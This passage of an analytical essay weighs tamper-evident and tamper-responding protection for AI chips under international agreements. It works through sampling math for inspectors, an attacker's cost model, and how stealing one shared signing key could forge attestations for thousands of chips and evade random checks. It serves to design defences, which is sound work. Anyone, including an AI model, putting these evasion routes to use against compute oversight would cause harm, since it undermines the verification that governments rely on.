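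Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that detects intrusion from changes in how radio waves travel inside an enclosure. Its developers have tested it only with metal probes. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a hiring post, jonathan h said the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gave no test results. No independent laboratory appears to have published an attempt to break into an enclosure around a current AI accelerator.

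### Should protection withstand a state?

Supporters of the strongest protection worry that detection could come too late. The 2024 memo argues that if a violation could cause a catastrophe, punishing it afterwards may be pointless. A state might also break an agreement openly, and a seal would not slow it down. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of experts to find a weakness, then setting up an industrial process to disable the protection on its whole fleet. Petrie and colleagues add that rival powers may be unable to agree on an inspector they all trust, in which case the device would have to do the inspector's job.

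Ansari argues for a different standard, based on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, watch sites remotely and visit them. They don't make it physically impossible for a state to divert uranium, but they make it likely that diversion will leave evidence. Ansari sets a separate goal for each kind of adversary:

| Adversary | Likely methods | Goal of protection |
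|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding rules or fees | Altered firmware, disguised work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group that isn't a state | Power analysis, voltage glitches on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State | Editing circuits, reading secrets with probes, backdoors added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari's main reason is that physical attacks don't scale. Even a very capable state would find it implausibly expensive to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Tamper evidence is also easier to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. It may be more politically acceptable too, because governments are wary of chips that a foreign power could disable.

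*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) argues that a state secretly violating a treaty loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender loses after one successful break-in. Each extra layer of detection therefore helps the defender.

Petrie and Aarne take a position between the two. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but want a tamper response when chips have to enforce rules on future use. This seems right, and it settles much of the dispute, because an attestation only provides information about a chip. If a state openly tears off the seals, the other parties know they can no longer trust its attestations.

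Petrie and Aarne cite research showing that experts could defeat tamper-evident seals from the Cold War, although they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals across a large share of a data centre unnoticed. MIRI suggests a seal made of clear resin with reflective particles scattered through it. The inspector photographs the random pattern and checks it on the next visit. Someone who broke the resin would have to reproduce the position of every particle to hide the damage.

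Cameras can monitor the chips between inspectors' visits. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the hardware's attestations with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. If a GPU stopped responding for an hour, an inspector could check whether anyone had opened its rack. The cameras would need their own seals and cryptographic keys, since the owner could otherwise replace the footage.

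A more basic problem is that some attacks leave no mark. The attacks on Intel's processors showed that listening to a server's memory doesn't damage it, so the owner only has to restore the case and its seals to hide the attack. Even when an inspection does confirm a theft, the stolen key may already have signed months of false reports.

Petrie and Aarne use the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that imperfect verification can still deter cheating. It is a poor example because the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention. Nuclear safeguards are a better model because they include routine inspections, but chips pose a problem that uranium does not, since one chip can sign a message on behalf of another.

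### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can't examine every chip in a large fleet, but a random sample reveals a lot. Suppose a fraction p of the fleet has been through an attack and that inspection always spots it. The formula for repeated glitch attempts then also gives the chance that n random checks find at least one case:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, if 2% of a large fleet has been tampered with, checking one randomly chosen chip has a 98% chance of missing the tampering. The chance that 149 such checks all miss it is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip.

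| Share of the fleet tampered with | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects the number of checks needed, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. A fleet of 10,000 chips and a fleet of a million both need about 149 checks. The inspector can spread the checks over several visits if the evidence doesn't disappear in between.

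The assumption that inspection always detects tampering is optimistic. If each check detects only half the cases, the inspector needs 299 checks to find tampering that affects 2% of chips. If each check detects one case in ten, the inspector needs 1,497. No number of checks would detect an attack that leaves no trace.

More thorough checks cost more. The least thorough check MIRI describes is looking at equipment from outside, which inspectors could do for most of a data centre. Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal hidden parts, and X-rays can show differences from the official design. Taking a device apart completely might expose even a well-hidden change, though MIRI isn't sure whether the inspector or the attacker would have the advantage. Destroying 149 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost about $4.5 million, so inspectors would probably use cheaper checks to decide which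 ones to destroy.

The inspector also has to choose which chips to check. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner might tamper with a few chips and report them lost. A missing chip should therefore count as a failed check, at least until the owner explains what happened to it.

### When an attack pays

An attacker first has to spend money developing a method, then pay to apply it to each chip. If development costs F, each chip costs c to attack, and each successful attack gains g, the profit from N chips is

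N × (g − c) − F

Suppose, again as an illustration, that an attack costs $1 million to develop and $500 per chip to carry out, and gains the attacker $5,000 per chip. The attacker makes $4,500 per chip before development costs, so the attack becomes profitable at 223 chips ($1 million ÷ $4,500 ≈ 222.2). If each chip instead costs $5,500 to attack, the attacker loses $500 per chip on top of the development cost and can never make a profit.

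| Chips attacked | Profit at $500 per chip | Profit at $5,500 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$550,000 | −$1,050,000 |
| 223 | $3,500 | −$1,111,500 |
| 1,000 | $3.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| 10,000 | $44 million | −$6 million |

Defenders of large fleets should concentrate on raising the attacker's cost per chip. Raising the development cost of an attack tenfold, to $10 million, only moves the break-even point to 2,223 chips, a small part of a large data centre. The research behind an attack can also leak or become public, and other attackers can then use it for free.

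*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) applies this reasoning to chips that stop working without a valid licence. Its design spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, so unlocking each chip would take thousands of precise edits. The aim is to stop a state from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, rather than to protect every chip. Ansari reports that each circuit would have about 40,000 transistors and that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but suspects that this leaves too little room for defences against glitches and power analysis.

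Inspection adds the risk of getting caught. If someone attacks 223 chips in a fleet of 10,000, just enough to make a profit of $3,500, then checking 149 chips at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming each check always detects an attack. Few smugglers would take that risk for $3,500. A state, however, may not care about profit. With SL5's assumed budget of $1 billion, it could pay $5,500 each to attack more than 180,000 chips, so deterrence would depend mostly on the chance of discovery.

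All of this assumes that the attacker has to break into each chip separately. That assumption can fail if the attacker steals a key that verifiers accept for many chips, such as the key that signs chips' certificates, a secret shared by a production batch, or the key of one guarantee processor that reports for a rack of GPUs.

Suppose extracting such a key costs $5,500 on top of the $1 million for development. The attacker pays this only once but still gains $5,000 for every chip whose attestations the key can sign. The attack is now profitable from 202 chips, and with 1,000 chips the profit is almost $4 million. Raising the extraction cost to $100,000 barely helps, since the attack is still profitable from 221 chips.

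Sampling also fails, because the attacker has tampered with only one device. In a fleet of 10,000, a random sample of 149 has about a 1.5% chance of including it. Ansari's point that physical attacks don't scale is true of breaking into chips, but not of forging reports when one key can sign them for thousands of chips.

If every chip has its own key, a verifier can accept only the public keys it has recorded for registered chips, so that cheating again requires attacking each chip separately. The verifier should also protect any key that can vouch for many chips far more strongly than the chips themselves, and keep it out of the owner's building if possible. If a guarantee processor has to sit beside the GPUs it reports on, limiting it to a few GPUs would reduce what an attacker gains from its key, but the data centre would need more of these processors.
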